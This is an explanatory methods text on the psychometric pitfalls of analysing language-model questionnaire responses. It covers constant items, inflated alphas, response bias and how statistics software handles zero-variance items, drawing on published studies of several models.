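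The best-known failure with personas at temperature zero seems to be another example of this problem. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) wrote 1,000 persona prompts from the demographic details of real participants in a BBC personality survey. GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4-Turbo answered 104 items under each persona, one item per request. These included the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, an older questionnaire related to the one Sühr and colleagues used.

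On those 44 items, the confirmatory factor analysis of the GPT-4 data failed because the covariance matrix had one negative eigenvalue and so was not positive definite. Petrov and colleagues think the most likely reason is high covariances between the factors, which would mean that the program couldn't separate the five traits. A constant item would have produced a zero eigenvalue, which rounding can turn into a very small negative number. The paper doesn't give the size of the negative eigenvalue, but it mentions no constant items for GPT-4.

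Petrov and colleagues found three constant items for GPT-3.5, out of 104: one on verbal aggression, one on anger and one on creative identity. The model's answer to each was the same under all 1,000 demographic personas. The researchers excluded these items before fitting their models.

The same GPT-4 version did better with 150 other personas, each made up of four or five random sentences about a person. The analysis ran, and the loadings were similar to human ones on every trait except neuroticism. Temperature was zero in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Petrov and colleagues point out that the random sentences contain more about how a person thinks and behaves, while demographic details are only weakly related to personality. The smaller number of personas might also have affected the result.

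### Thresholds and difficulties that run off to infinity

Ordinary factor analysis treats the answers 1 to 5 as measurements. Ordinal methods treat them as ordered categories. They assume that each respondent has an unobserved opinion on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into the five answers. On item A, one persona answered 2, three answered 3 and one answered 4. If opinions follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold between 2 and 3 is −0.84, the point with 20% of the distribution below it, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.84.

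Nobody answered 3 or lower on item D, so the threshold between 3 and 4 must have 0% of the distribution below it, which puts it at minus infinity. Nobody answered 5 either, so the threshold between 4 and 5 is plus infinity. Ordinal factor analysis also needs polychoric correlations, which estimate how the underlying opinions correlate. If D's thresholds are infinite, every possible correlation with item A predicts the observed answers equally well, so the correlation can't be estimated from the data.

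Programs usually estimate polychoric correlations one pair at a time, so the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues even if every item varies. Lorenzo-Seva and Ferrando (2021), in *Not Positive Definite Correlation Matrices in Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, examine this problem and describe factor analysis of polychoric correlations as widely used, especially early in the development of a questionnaire. A researcher who switches to ordinal methods to treat five-point answers more correctly may therefore run into a different kind of failure.

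Item response models predict the probability of each answer from the respondent's trait level. The simplest is the Rasch model. For a yes/no item $j$ and a respondent with trait level $w_i$, it is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which yes and no are equally likely. The unit of $w_i$ and $\delta_j$ is the logit. If 100 personas all have a trait level of 0 and all answer yes, a difficulty of −5 gives this result a probability of 0.51. A difficulty of −7 raises the probability to 0.91 and −10 raises it to 0.995. A lower difficulty always fits better, so maximum likelihood has no finite answer.

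If one respondent answers differently from the rest, the estimate is finite but depends on that respondent. The estimated difficulty is −4.6 if 99 of the 100 personas answer yes, and −11.0 if 60,359 out of 60,360 do. Some models also estimate how sharply an item separates high from low trait levels, but a constant item contains no information about this.

A respondent who chooses the highest answer on every item likewise has an estimated trait level of plus infinity, because no item is hard enough to set an upper limit on the estimate.

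For items with more than two answers, the rating scale model gives each step between neighbouring answers its own threshold $\tau_s$, which all items share:

$$\ln\frac{P_s}{P_{s-1}} = w_i - \delta_j - \tau_s$$

If nobody chooses an item's lowest answer, the estimate of its first threshold goes to minus infinity. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* reports a case close to this. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered 14 items on digital skills at temperature 1, on a four-point scale, under 1,300 Korean personas. On the seven items about personal computers, it chose "not at all" in only 16 of 9,100 answers (0.2%), and never on three of the items. Among 6,245 Korean adults, 21.5% of answers to the seven items were "not at all". Estimation on the model's answers did not converge after 2,000 iterations.

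On the seven items about mobile devices, with 27 answers in the lowest category, the program did finish. It estimated these thresholds:

| Step | People | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | −2.25 | −14.7 |
| From 2 to 3 | −0.72 | 3.8 |
| From 3 to 4 | 2.97 | 10.9 |

For a respondent whose trait level equals the item's difficulty, a 2 is about nine times as likely as a 1 under the human thresholds and 2.4 million times as likely under the model's. The other two thresholds are also hard to interpret individually, because the study fixed the sum of the three at 0, so an extremely low first threshold pushes the others up. The distance between these two doesn't depend on this convention. It is 7.1 for the model and 3.7 for people, so the model's answers also concentrated on 3 more than people's did.

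A response category that almost nobody uses is enough to cause this failure, even if none of these 14 items is constant. Checking the table for zero-variance columns would therefore not have predicted it.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by estimating the difficulties and thresholds from human answers and applying them unchanged to the language model's answers. The digital skills study also did this, which allowed every persona to get a score on the human scale. On the computer items, 11.2% of the personas always chose the highest answer, so the study used a method that gives finite estimates for such respondents. But fixed human values can't show whether the items work the same way for the language model. On 12 of the 14 items, the personas' answers were more predictable than the Rasch model predicts.

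### Comparing models with people

Before comparing average trait scores between groups, psychologists test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same trait level answer an item the same way whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write this as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of answers and $v$ is the group. The usual test fits one factor model to both groups at once. It first lets the loadings differ between them, then forces the loadings to be equal and checks whether the fit gets much worse. Stricter versions also equate the average answers that the model predicts for a given trait level, and then the unexplained variances.

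If an item is constant in the language model's answers but varies among people, the test can't run, because the language model's covariance matrix is singular. This happens even though the item is an obvious candidate for a difference between the groups. Neither Sühr and colleagues nor Peereboom and colleagues reached this test, because their factor models had already failed or fitted poorly on the language models' answers, including on items that varied.

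Ordinal versions of the test can fail even if every item varies in both groups. They compare thresholds, so both groups normally have to use the same set of answers. Otto (2014) describes a failure of this kind in *empty categories of variables*, a question to the user forum of the statistics package lavaan. Nobody in a group of 150 people had chosen 1 on a certain item, and the program stopped with the message that "some categories" of the item "are empty in group 2". A small sample of people can cause this problem, and more respondents would probably solve it. But the 1,300 personas in the digital skills study still left the lowest answer unused on three computer items, although the human sample used it often.

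### Factor analyses of newer models

Apart from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, the models behind these failures date from 2023 and early 2024. Factor analyses of more recent models often run, partly because researchers put different models in the rows of the response table. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models at temperature 1. They removed items that were constant across models and excluded any table with fewer than two varying items. They used PCA, which can handle a singular matrix, when the models with complete answers didn't outnumber the items. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores.

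*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* ran an exploratory factor analysis on 240 items and 375 rows, made up of 15 runs from each of 25 models. Every item varied within each model, and five factors explained 31.2% of the variance. The rows from one model are repeated runs, not independent respondents, so the factors from such an analysis may largely reflect differences between the 25 models.

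Factor analysis gives mixed results when the rows are personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran exploratory factor analyses on the answers of 37 recent models, each under 100 personas. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the loadings of 10 models were no closer to the human loadings than they would be with the items randomly shuffled. They also tried an approximate test of measurement invariance but left it out of their scores because the confirmatory models didn't converge reliably. They attribute this to the small sample and some short scales, not to constant items.

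*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "both trivial and irrelevant" to treat convergence, loadings or measurement invariance as signs of a model's ability to simulate personality, and points out that human data often fail the same tests. Peereboom and colleagues' human sample partly supports this objection. Its comparative fit index, a widely used measure of fit, was only 0.75 on the HEXACO-60, when it should be at least 0.95. A poor fit in a language model's answers is therefore weak evidence against the model unless people do clearly better on the same items. The objection is weaker for constant items, because the human answers in that study varied enough for every check that GPT-4-Turbo's answers made impossible.

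## Almost constant items and coefficients that look normal

A constant item usually produces an error message or an empty cell, so the researcher notices it. If just one persona answers differently, the item has nonzero variance and the analysis may run without warning. The results can then depend on that one persona, and the coefficients psychologists check can look as good as those from a human sample.

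### One persona out of a hundred

Suppose 99 of 100 personas answer 4 to an item and one answers 3. The item has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A second item has the same pattern. If the same persona gave both 3s, the two columns are identical and correlate at exactly 1. If two different personas gave them, the correlation among $n$ respondents is

$$r = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

which is about −0.01 for 100 personas. No other value is possible, so the correlation between the two items depends entirely on which row contains the second 3. The size of the departure makes no difference. A 1 in place of the 3 would give the same correlation, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. In standardised units, the persona that departs is 9.9 standard deviations from the mean either way.

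Chance alone produces many such matches in a long questionnaire. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs. If one persona, chosen at random separately for each item, answers 3, any two items have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing that persona, so about 18 pairs would correlate perfectly.

Identical columns make the correlation matrix singular, which may at least stop a factor analysis. A slightly less regular pattern gets through. Take four items and 100 personas. One persona answers 3 to all four items. On each item one further persona also answers 3, a different one each time. The other 95 personas answer 4 throughout. These are the usual checks, with and without the persona that departs on every item:

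| Check | All 100 personas | Without that persona |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two items | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Cronbach's alpha (customary minimum 0.70) | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Bartlett's $\chi^2$ (12.6 needed for significance) | 108 | 0.06 |
| KMO (minimum 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.47 | 1.01 |

With all 100 personas, a one-factor model fits the correlations perfectly and gives every item a loading of 0.70. A researcher would normally take this as good evidence of a single trait, but it comes from one persona's answers. That persona may differ from the others, and repeated runs could show whether it keeps giving 3s, but they couldn't show that the four items vary together among personas in general.

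Almost constant items can also form groups for reasons unrelated to their content. If one persona departs from the common answer on one item and ten do on another, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.30, even if the one is among the ten. Two items with the same small number of departures can correlate at 1. A factor analysis may therefore group items partly by how rarely personas depart from the common answer.

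Using covariances instead of correlations reduces the problem, because an item with a variance of 0.01 then has little weight. But most analyses standardise the items first, which gives an item with one unusual answer as much weight as one on which the personas are evenly divided.

### Why a narrow spread can leave alpha unchanged

Every item in a questionnaire can have low variance without any of them being almost constant. Alpha is a poor way to detect this because it depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total, not on the size of either. If every answer moves halfway towards its item's mean, all variances fall to a quarter. For items A, B and C in the invented table of five personas, the summed item variances fall from 2 to 0.5 and the variance of the total falls from 4.5 to 1.125. The ratio is 0.44 in both cases, so alpha stays at 0.83, as it would even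 if the deviations from the mean shrank to a hundredth of their size.

Alpha does change if the items' shared variance shrinks by a different proportion from their unshared variance. Like alpha, the table below treats the average covariance of A, B and C as the shared part of each item's variance and the remainder as unshared.

| Change to items A, B and C | Summed item variances | Variance of total | Alpha |
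|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.50 | 0.83 |
| All deviations halved | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| Shared variance halved | 1.38 | 2.63 | 0.71 |
| Unshared variance halved | 1.63 | 4.13 | 0.91 |
| Shared variance cut to a quarter, unshared to an eighth | 0.41 | 1.03 | 0.91 |

Alpha tends to be lower in a group of people who are unusually alike on a trait, because the trait varies less between them but their answers to individual items still contain some random variation. A language model's personas may differ less on the trait and also answer with less random variation. Alpha can then stay the same or even rise, although the answers have lost most of the spread found in human data.

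### High alphas without the low end of the scale

In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, gpt-oss-120b answered seven items on computer skills and seven on mobile devices as Korean personas. Its alphas were close to those for people, although its answers varied much less. On the computer items, alpha was 0.944 for the model and 0.965 for people, while the model's summed item variances were 45% of the human figure and its total score variance was 41%. On the mobile items, alpha was 0.937 for the model and 0.938 for people, while the model's summed item variances and total score variance were both 51% of the human figures.

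A simulation in the study helps to explain why alpha barely moved. It generated answers from the Rasch model fitted to people, but gave the simulated respondents the personas' higher average skill and narrower range of skill. Alpha fell by about 0.055 in the simulation, but by only 0.021 and 0.001 in gpt-oss-120b's own answers, because those answers were also unusually predictable. When 200 personas answered three times each, the variance of scores within a persona was 38% of what the human model implies for the computer items and 34% for the mobile items. The smaller differences between personas lowered alpha, but the smaller error in their answers raised it by nearly as much.

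The missing variance came mostly from the ends of the scale. Among the adults, 14.2% answered "not at all" to all seven computer items, as did 86.3% of those aged 60 or over with at most a primary education. None of the 1,300 personas did. Someone who tested the questionnaire only on the model would have merged the two lowest answers and added harder items. In the human data, merging those answers raises the share of people with the lowest possible score from 13.7% to 25.8%, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between those people.

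The personas contained little information about digital skills, but this explains only part of the gap. Adding real respondents' details about their devices and internet use raised the share of "not at all" answers on the computer items from 0.2% to 1.25%. Twenty-five of these personas stated that the person hadn't used the internet in the past month. For these, the model answered "not at all" to 17% of the computer items and "not really" to 75%, so its answers reflected the added information but usually weren't the lowest option. Real respondents who reported the same thing answered "not at all" to 78%.

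### Subscales that merge

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's August 2026 audit of 37 models suggests that this combination of low variance and high alpha is common. For the median model, the standard deviation of an item was 0.55 of the human value on a work performance questionnaire and 0.47 on a work engagement one, or about 30% and 22% of the human variance. Yet alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations, with a median difference of 0.05. On the 18 items about attitudes to change, every model's alpha was within 0.08 of the human one.

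Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher alphas to the narrow range, arguing that less variable answers are more consistent. That can't be the full explanation, because shrinking all deviations by the same factor doesn't change alpha. The variance that items don't share must have shrunk by a larger proportion than the variance they share.

Too much shared variance also makes different subscales hard to tell apart. The usual check is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between the items of two subscales by the average correlation within them. If the ratio is above 0.85, psychologists usually conclude that the subscales don't measure distinct things. Some overlap is normal, and 4 of 12 pairs exceeded this limit in the human data. For the models, an average of 67% of the pairs with a defined ratio exceeded it. Several models had ratios above 1,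 which means that items from different subscales correlated more strongly on average than items from the same one.

Only five of the 12 ratios could be calculated for GPT-5.4-mini, the model that nearly always answered "I don't like changes" with a 2, presumably because of constant items. Three of those five pairs (60%) were above the limit. The published count treats the seven undefined pairs as distinct, which makes the model appear to do better than people on this check.

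Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two mechanisms. A model may reduce a detailed persona to one general quality, such as "hardworking", and answer everything accordingly. Because it filled in each persona's whole questionnaire in a single reply, it may also reuse an earlier number for a similarly worded item. They didn't test either idea. The Korean study sent each item in a separate request and still found alphas of about 0.94, so the persona text can be enough to make a model this consistent, even when it can't see its earlier answers.

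Later analyses can go wrong even when alpha looks normal. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used attitudes to change and work engagement to predict work performance. A regression fitted to people's answers explained 28% of the variance in other people's performance. Regressions fitted to the models' answers had an average $R^2$ of −0.14 for those same people, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest value, −1.79. A slope estimated from a very narrow range of scores may be far off for people, whose scores vary much more.

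The audit also tested seven chains in which one variable might influence another through a third, such as attitudes to change affecting absorption in work through task performance. It used only chains for which the human data showed no clear indirect effect. The models' pooled answers produced a significant indirect effect in four of the seven chains, and GPT-5.4-mini's answers alone did so in six. A researcher looking for new relationships in such data could easily find some that don't exist among people.

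### Item variance reported next to alpha

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reported the average item variance alongside alpha to show what alpha leaves out. It repeated a 2005 study of 270 American workers, using Qwen3 14B at temperature 0.6 to answer 22 items about retirement on a seven-point scale. The personas came from real respondents to the 2004 US General Social Survey. Some contained three attributes (age, gender and country), some contained seven, and some also included the respondent's answers to an average of 465 survey questions.

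| Scale | Alpha, people | Alpha, 3 attributes | Alpha, 7 attributes | Alpha, survey answers | Item variance, 3 attributes | Item variance, 7 attributes | Item variance, survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Financial knowledge | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
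| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 1.85 |

The personas with seven attributes came closest to people on alpha, within 0.04 of the human value on every scale. But on the six items about the future, their variance was only about half that of the personas with survey answers. Their answers to these items were also more repetitive, with the ten most common combinations accounting for 32% of the personas, compared with 9% of those with survey answers.

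A narrow spread doesn't always come with a high alpha. On the same six items, 224 personas with three attributes produced only 27 different combinations of answers. Each item hardly varied, and the little variation that remained was mostly not shared between items, so alpha was 0.20.

Garzón and colleagues conclude that the personas with seven attributes reach a human-like alpha through stereotyped answers, which rise and fall together within a narrow range. This explanation fits the items about the future better than those about risk tolerance, where these personas had slightly more item variance than the personas with survey answers. Garzón and colleagues had no item-level answers from the original 270 workers, so we don't know which item variances are closest to the human ones.

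More variance didn't make the results reliably match human ones either. In the 2005 study, the effect of risk tolerance on saving depended on how much people thought about the future and how much they knew. The personas with seven attributes reproduced none of these interactions. The personas with survey answers produced significant interactions, but the one between risk tolerance and thinking about the future had the opposite sign, and another didn't appear in the human data. Item variance shows something that alpha can't, but it has to be compared with a human figure, and it doesn't show whether the differences are between the right personas.

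### Uniform responders and preferences for one end of the scale

When the rows of the response table are models, alpha can be high because some models answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item is about. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, with greedy decoding, no personas and a separate chat for each item. Five models were uniform responders, meaning they gave the same number for every item: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B and TildeOpen-30B.

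A uniform responder is the extreme case of what Meyer and colleagues call response bias, a tendency towards high or low numbers regardless of content. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Without recoding, and with enough items to average out the noise, a respondent's mean answers to the ordinary items ($F_i$) and to the reverse-keyed items ($R_i$) are

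$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

A higher trait level raises one mean and lowers the other, while a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two means across respondents is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Each mean has the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so the correlation is

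$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and the share of this variance that comes from bias is $(1+\rho)/2$. A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias.

For 20,993 people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits, so bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variance. For the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90%.

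The five uniform responders raise the correlations because their two means are identical. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale has a bias of +1 and an estimated trait level of exactly 3, the midpoint. Without these five models, the correlations fell to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still corresponds to a bias share of 78 to 87%. They stayed positive because the other 51 models also differed more in bias than in the trait. A search for constant rows would miss a model that averages 3.8 on ordinary items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones, even though its bias is +0.6 and its trait level is only 0.2 above the midpoint.

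Response bias can produce a high alpha on its own. Suppose respondents don't differ at all on the trait, and the bias and the noise each have a variance of 1. For a questionnaire of ten items, alpha after the usual recoding depends on how many of them are reverse-keyed:

| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −1.11 |

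If a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, a respondent who favours high numbers scores high on everything, just like a respondent with a high trait level. Recoding reverses the bias on reverse-keyed items, so adding them increasingly cancels the bias in the total score.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. In the choice tasks, an item counts as reverse-keyed if the risky option has the other label. For the models, the share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −0.41 for people. Where few or no items were reverse-keyed, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the correlations between items were close to zero, and one choice task had an alpha of −0.52. The relationship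 held in all ten variants of the procedure, including some that showed the model the preceding items or reversed the answer scale.

Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

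These results seem to contradict Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who found a negative correlation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items in all 31 models they tested for it. The results probably differ mainly because they compared personas within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models. If a model's answers are half a point too high under every persona, the item means rise by half a point, but the variances and correlations among its personas stay the same. When each row is a different model, differences in bias between the models add to the variance. The same would happen if a researcher combined personas from several models in one response table, even if each model's own answers had passed Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's test.

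## Deleting, keeping or altering constant items after data collection

A researcher who finds constant items after data collection can delete them, keep them, alter the values until the analysis runs, or exclude the language model entirely. Many researchers don't choose deliberately, because their software applies one of these options by default.

### What statistics programs do

SPSS, a program widely used in the social sciences, stops its factor analysis when an item has zero variance. The warning, reproduced in IBM's *Factor Analysis returns error that there are fewer than 2 cases*, lists this as one of four possible problems but doesn't name the item. It ends with "No further statistics will be computed".

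The R package lavaan, which fits confirmatory factor models, also stops when an item is constant. Kelly Lam (2020) posted its error message in *Unable to run SEM because of zero variance categorical dummy variables*: "some variables have no values (only missings) or no variance". If the data contain two groups, such as people and a language model, lavaan checks each group separately, and an item that is constant in either one stops the analysis of both. Statistica, the program described in TIBCO's manual, lets the user either remove the item or do without the correlation matrix.

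The R package psych deletes constant items by default when it calculates Cronbach's alpha. It names each one in a warning that the item "had no variance and was deleted but still is counted in the score". According to R Documentation's *Find two estimates of reliability*, such items add nothing to reliability but contribute to the total score. For the invented table of five personas, psych would therefore report an alpha of 0.83 from items A, B and C but average each persona's answers over all four items. Leaving constant items out of alpha but keeping them in the score is usually sensible.

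Scores can be wrong when a constant item is reverse-keyed. The function can recode reverse-keyed items automatically by finding those whose answers move in the opposite direction to the rest, but the answers to a constant item don't vary. The function therefore doesn't reverse constant items, according to a comment in the source code published by the Personality Project. If D were reverse-keyed, its 4s should count as 2s, but the function would add 4s and make every persona's average half a point too high. The differences between personas would still be right, but a comparison with another model's average would be wrong.

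Another psych function, for repeated measurements, calculates a separate alpha for each person. In the forum question *Cannot calculate reliability for Diary Data*, it only printed a warning that an item had no variance for one person, with the advice to "Proceed with caution". A researcher who uses personas instead of people and repeated greedy runs instead of days should expect this warning for almost every persona.

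Programs also report zero variance for items that vary. In IBM's *CATPCA error message states some variables have 0 variance*, an SPSS procedure rejected yes/no items coded 0 and 1, although a frequency table showed both answers. The procedure probably treated the zeros as missing. Missing answers were also the suspected cause of Kelly Lam's error. Many programs drop every respondent with a missing answer, which can leave an item constant among the remaining respondents.

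In a study of 50 models, Plisiecki and colleagues removed two items of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire because the answers did not vary across the 31 models with complete data. When they later used all available answers, only one of the two items was constant. This can easily happen when some models refuse some questions, so it is worth checking all available answers to an item before deleting it.

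### Deletion changes the questionnaire

Deleting the constant items lets the analysis run, but on a different questionnaire. In an extreme case, only two of Plisiecki and colleagues' 50 models answered every item of the COPE Inventory, a 60-item questionnaire about coping with stress. These two gave the same answers to 30 items, which the procedure removed, so the analysis covered only the 30 items on which they disagreed. A single component then explained 100% of the variance. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that this must happen with two respondents, because two points always lie on one line, and that it isn't evidence of a stable trait.

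The effect is smaller with more respondents but goes in the same direction. Deletion removes the items on which the model's answers are most uniform, so its remaining answers look more varied. In the invented table, deleting D raises the average item variance from 0.50 to 0.67. It also raises the standard deviation of the personas' average scores from 0.53 to 0.71, because the same differences between total scores are now divided by three instead of four.

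Ahn and colleagues excluded outcomes with zero variance from their median ratio of model spread to human spread and reported them separately. In the dataset where 28 of 556 outcomes were constant, counting those 28 as zeros would lower the median only to about the 47th percentile of the other 528 ratios. The median would fall much further if a third of the outcomes were constant.

The deleted items also tend to share a theme, such as theft, bribery and terrorism in the Singapore study. Deleting GPT-4-Turbo's constant items would have removed sadistic cruelty from the questionnaire altogether. A questionnaire on morality or dark traits may lose its most extreme statements, so its scores would describe a milder version of the trait.

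Deleting constant items makes comparisons between models unreliable if each model loses different items. Suppose two models have the same average answers to items A to D (3, 3, 3 and 4), but D is constant for one model and A for the other. After deletion, the first model's average score is 3.00 and the second's is 3.33. Their factors aren't comparable either, because a factor depends on which items go into the analysis.

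The researcher can avoid this by deleting an item for every model if it is constant for any of them. But each additional model can then shorten the questionnaire further. If ten models each had three constant items with no overlap, a 60-item questionnaire would lose half its items.

Chance also affects which items are deleted. GPT-5.4-mini had a 60 to 66% chance of giving only 2s to "I don't like changes", so two researchers who each asked its 28 personas once would disagree about whether to delete the item 45 to 48% of the time. Neither psych nor lavaan would prevent this, because both react only to a variance of exactly zero and accept an item if a single persona answers differently.

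### Keeping the item

Keeping a constant item preserves the questionnaire's average score, so researchers can compare it with other models' scores or published human averages. The item does not change how the total score correlates with other measures, but it lowers Cronbach's alpha and gives no information about which items belong together.

The average of a constant item can still be informative. If every persona answers 4 and people average 2.5, the model is off by 1.5 points, and deleting the item would remove that error from the results.

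Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept their nearly constant emotion ratings and changed the statistics. The original human study had used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. ANOVA broke down because the ratings hardly varied within groups. The researchers replaced it with the Mann–Whitney U test and the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If five people answered item D with 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, their distance from five 4s would be 0.8, although the averages differ by only 0.4. The distance is larger because it also reflects the difference in spread.

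Changing the statistics for the model alone would have made the comparison unfair, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also reanalysed the human data with the new methods. All the original findings held. This approach works for questions about how a model's answers differ from people's, but it can't replace a factor analysis.

### Adding noise or a ridge term

Some remedies change the numbers so that a factor analysis accepts the item. A ridge term is a small constant added to every item's variance, while the covariances stay the same. For item D and a ridge term of $a$, the correlation with A becomes

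$$r_{AD} = \frac{0}{\sqrt{0.5+a}\,\sqrt{a}} = 0$$

The matrix now has an inverse, so the analysis runs. But D's covariances are still zero, and its correlation with A, which was undefined, is now zero, as if the researcher had observed that D varies independently of A.

The researcher has to add the ridge term before converting covariances to correlations, because a constant item's correlations come out as 0/0, which is still undefined after adding a small number. Plisiecki and colleagues added 0.000001 to the diagonal of their correlation matrices, but they had already removed the constant items, so this only guarded against other numerical problems. lavaan also has a ridge option, which adds a small constant when a matrix is not positive definite, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Ridge Option for non-positive definite sample covariance matrix*. This doesn't help with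 a constant item in an ordinary response table, because lavaan checks the variances and stops before it applies the ridge.

Random jitter means adding a small random number to each answer. Because these numbers are independent of the other items, D's true covariances remain zero, but its covariances in any one set of answers do not. Suppose the five 4s become 3.9, 4.1, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.0. The table shows how this changes D's correlations and standardised alpha, which is calculated from correlations.

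| Treatment of item D | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C | Standardised alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Deleted | – | – | – | 0.84 |
| Very small ridge term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Jitter as above | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Same jitter with signs reversed | −0.71 | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0.31 |

Using less jitter doesn't help. Adding or subtracting 0.001 instead of 0.1 gives the same correlations, because the formula divides by D's standard deviation.

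More respondents help, but not enough in a long questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-4 100 times and got constant answers to 18 of 60 items. If they had jittered these items instead of excluding them, 909 pairs of items would have included at least one that was pure noise. About 45 of those pairs would have shown a statistically significant correlation by chance. Several eigenvalues from the noise would probably also have exceeded 1, the usual threshold for keeping a factor.

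A ridge term avoids these accidental correlations but can make the factor model look better supported than it is. For items A, B and C, a one-factor model estimates three loadings from three covariances, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. Adding a constant item, D, adds three covariances but only one loading, which gives the model two degrees of freedom. D's covariances are all zero, and a loading of zero predicts them perfectly. The program then reports a perfect fit, although D's answers contain no evidence about the factor.

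A larger ridge term also weakens the correlations between the items that vary. With $a = 0.1$, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.71 to 0.62. A ridge term makes more sense when every item varies and the matrix is singular for another reason, such as two nearly identical columns. Even then, the researcher should try several sizes.

### Merging categories or dropping the model

Researchers often merge neighbouring answers when few respondents use one of them. This can't help with a constant item. If every persona answered 4, merging 4 and 5 into "agree" still leaves every answer the same. Merging can also create constant items, because an item that received only 4s and 5s loses all its variance.

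Merging categories can help when an item varies but has an empty category, such as "not at all" on some of the digital skills items. The estimation may then converge, but the merged scale no longer shows that the model avoided an answer people often gave.

Researchers sometimes have to drop a whole model from an analysis. Peereboom and colleagues, for example, left GPT-4-Turbo out of their factor analyses and explained why. If a paper mentions only the models that remain, readers might conclude that language models generally produce analysable data, because they don't know that the models with the most uniform answers were excluded. The excluded model's average answers and number of constant items are still usable and belong in the results.

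### When human test development is a good precedent

Researchers ordinarily delete constant items from human data. In *Reliability Analysis*, a thread on the forum of the statistics program jamovi, a user with a constant item was advised to "just eliminate" it because such items don't distinguish between respondents. This is good advice for someone developing a new questionnaire, since a pilot study is meant to find items that work in the intended population, and an item that everyone answers identically only makes the questionnaire longer.

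The precedent applies when a researcher is developing a questionnaire for language models. The researcher can delete items after a pilot, write replacements that cover the same content, fix one set of items for all models and then collect new answers. Even then, deletion isn't always the best choice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* kept its four almost constant items for the factor analysis because removing items beforehand can bias the result. The pilot should use the temperature planned for the main study, since an item that is constant under greedy decoding may vary at temperature 1.

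Deleting constant items carries over poorly to language models when the questionnaire already works for people and the researcher wants to know whether a model can stand in for them. The items are already known to distinguish between people, so if all personas give the same answer to one of them, the simulation has failed to reproduce a human difference. Deleting the item removes the evidence of that failure. Deletion also causes problems when testing whether a model's answers have the human factor structure, because that structure includes the deleted items.

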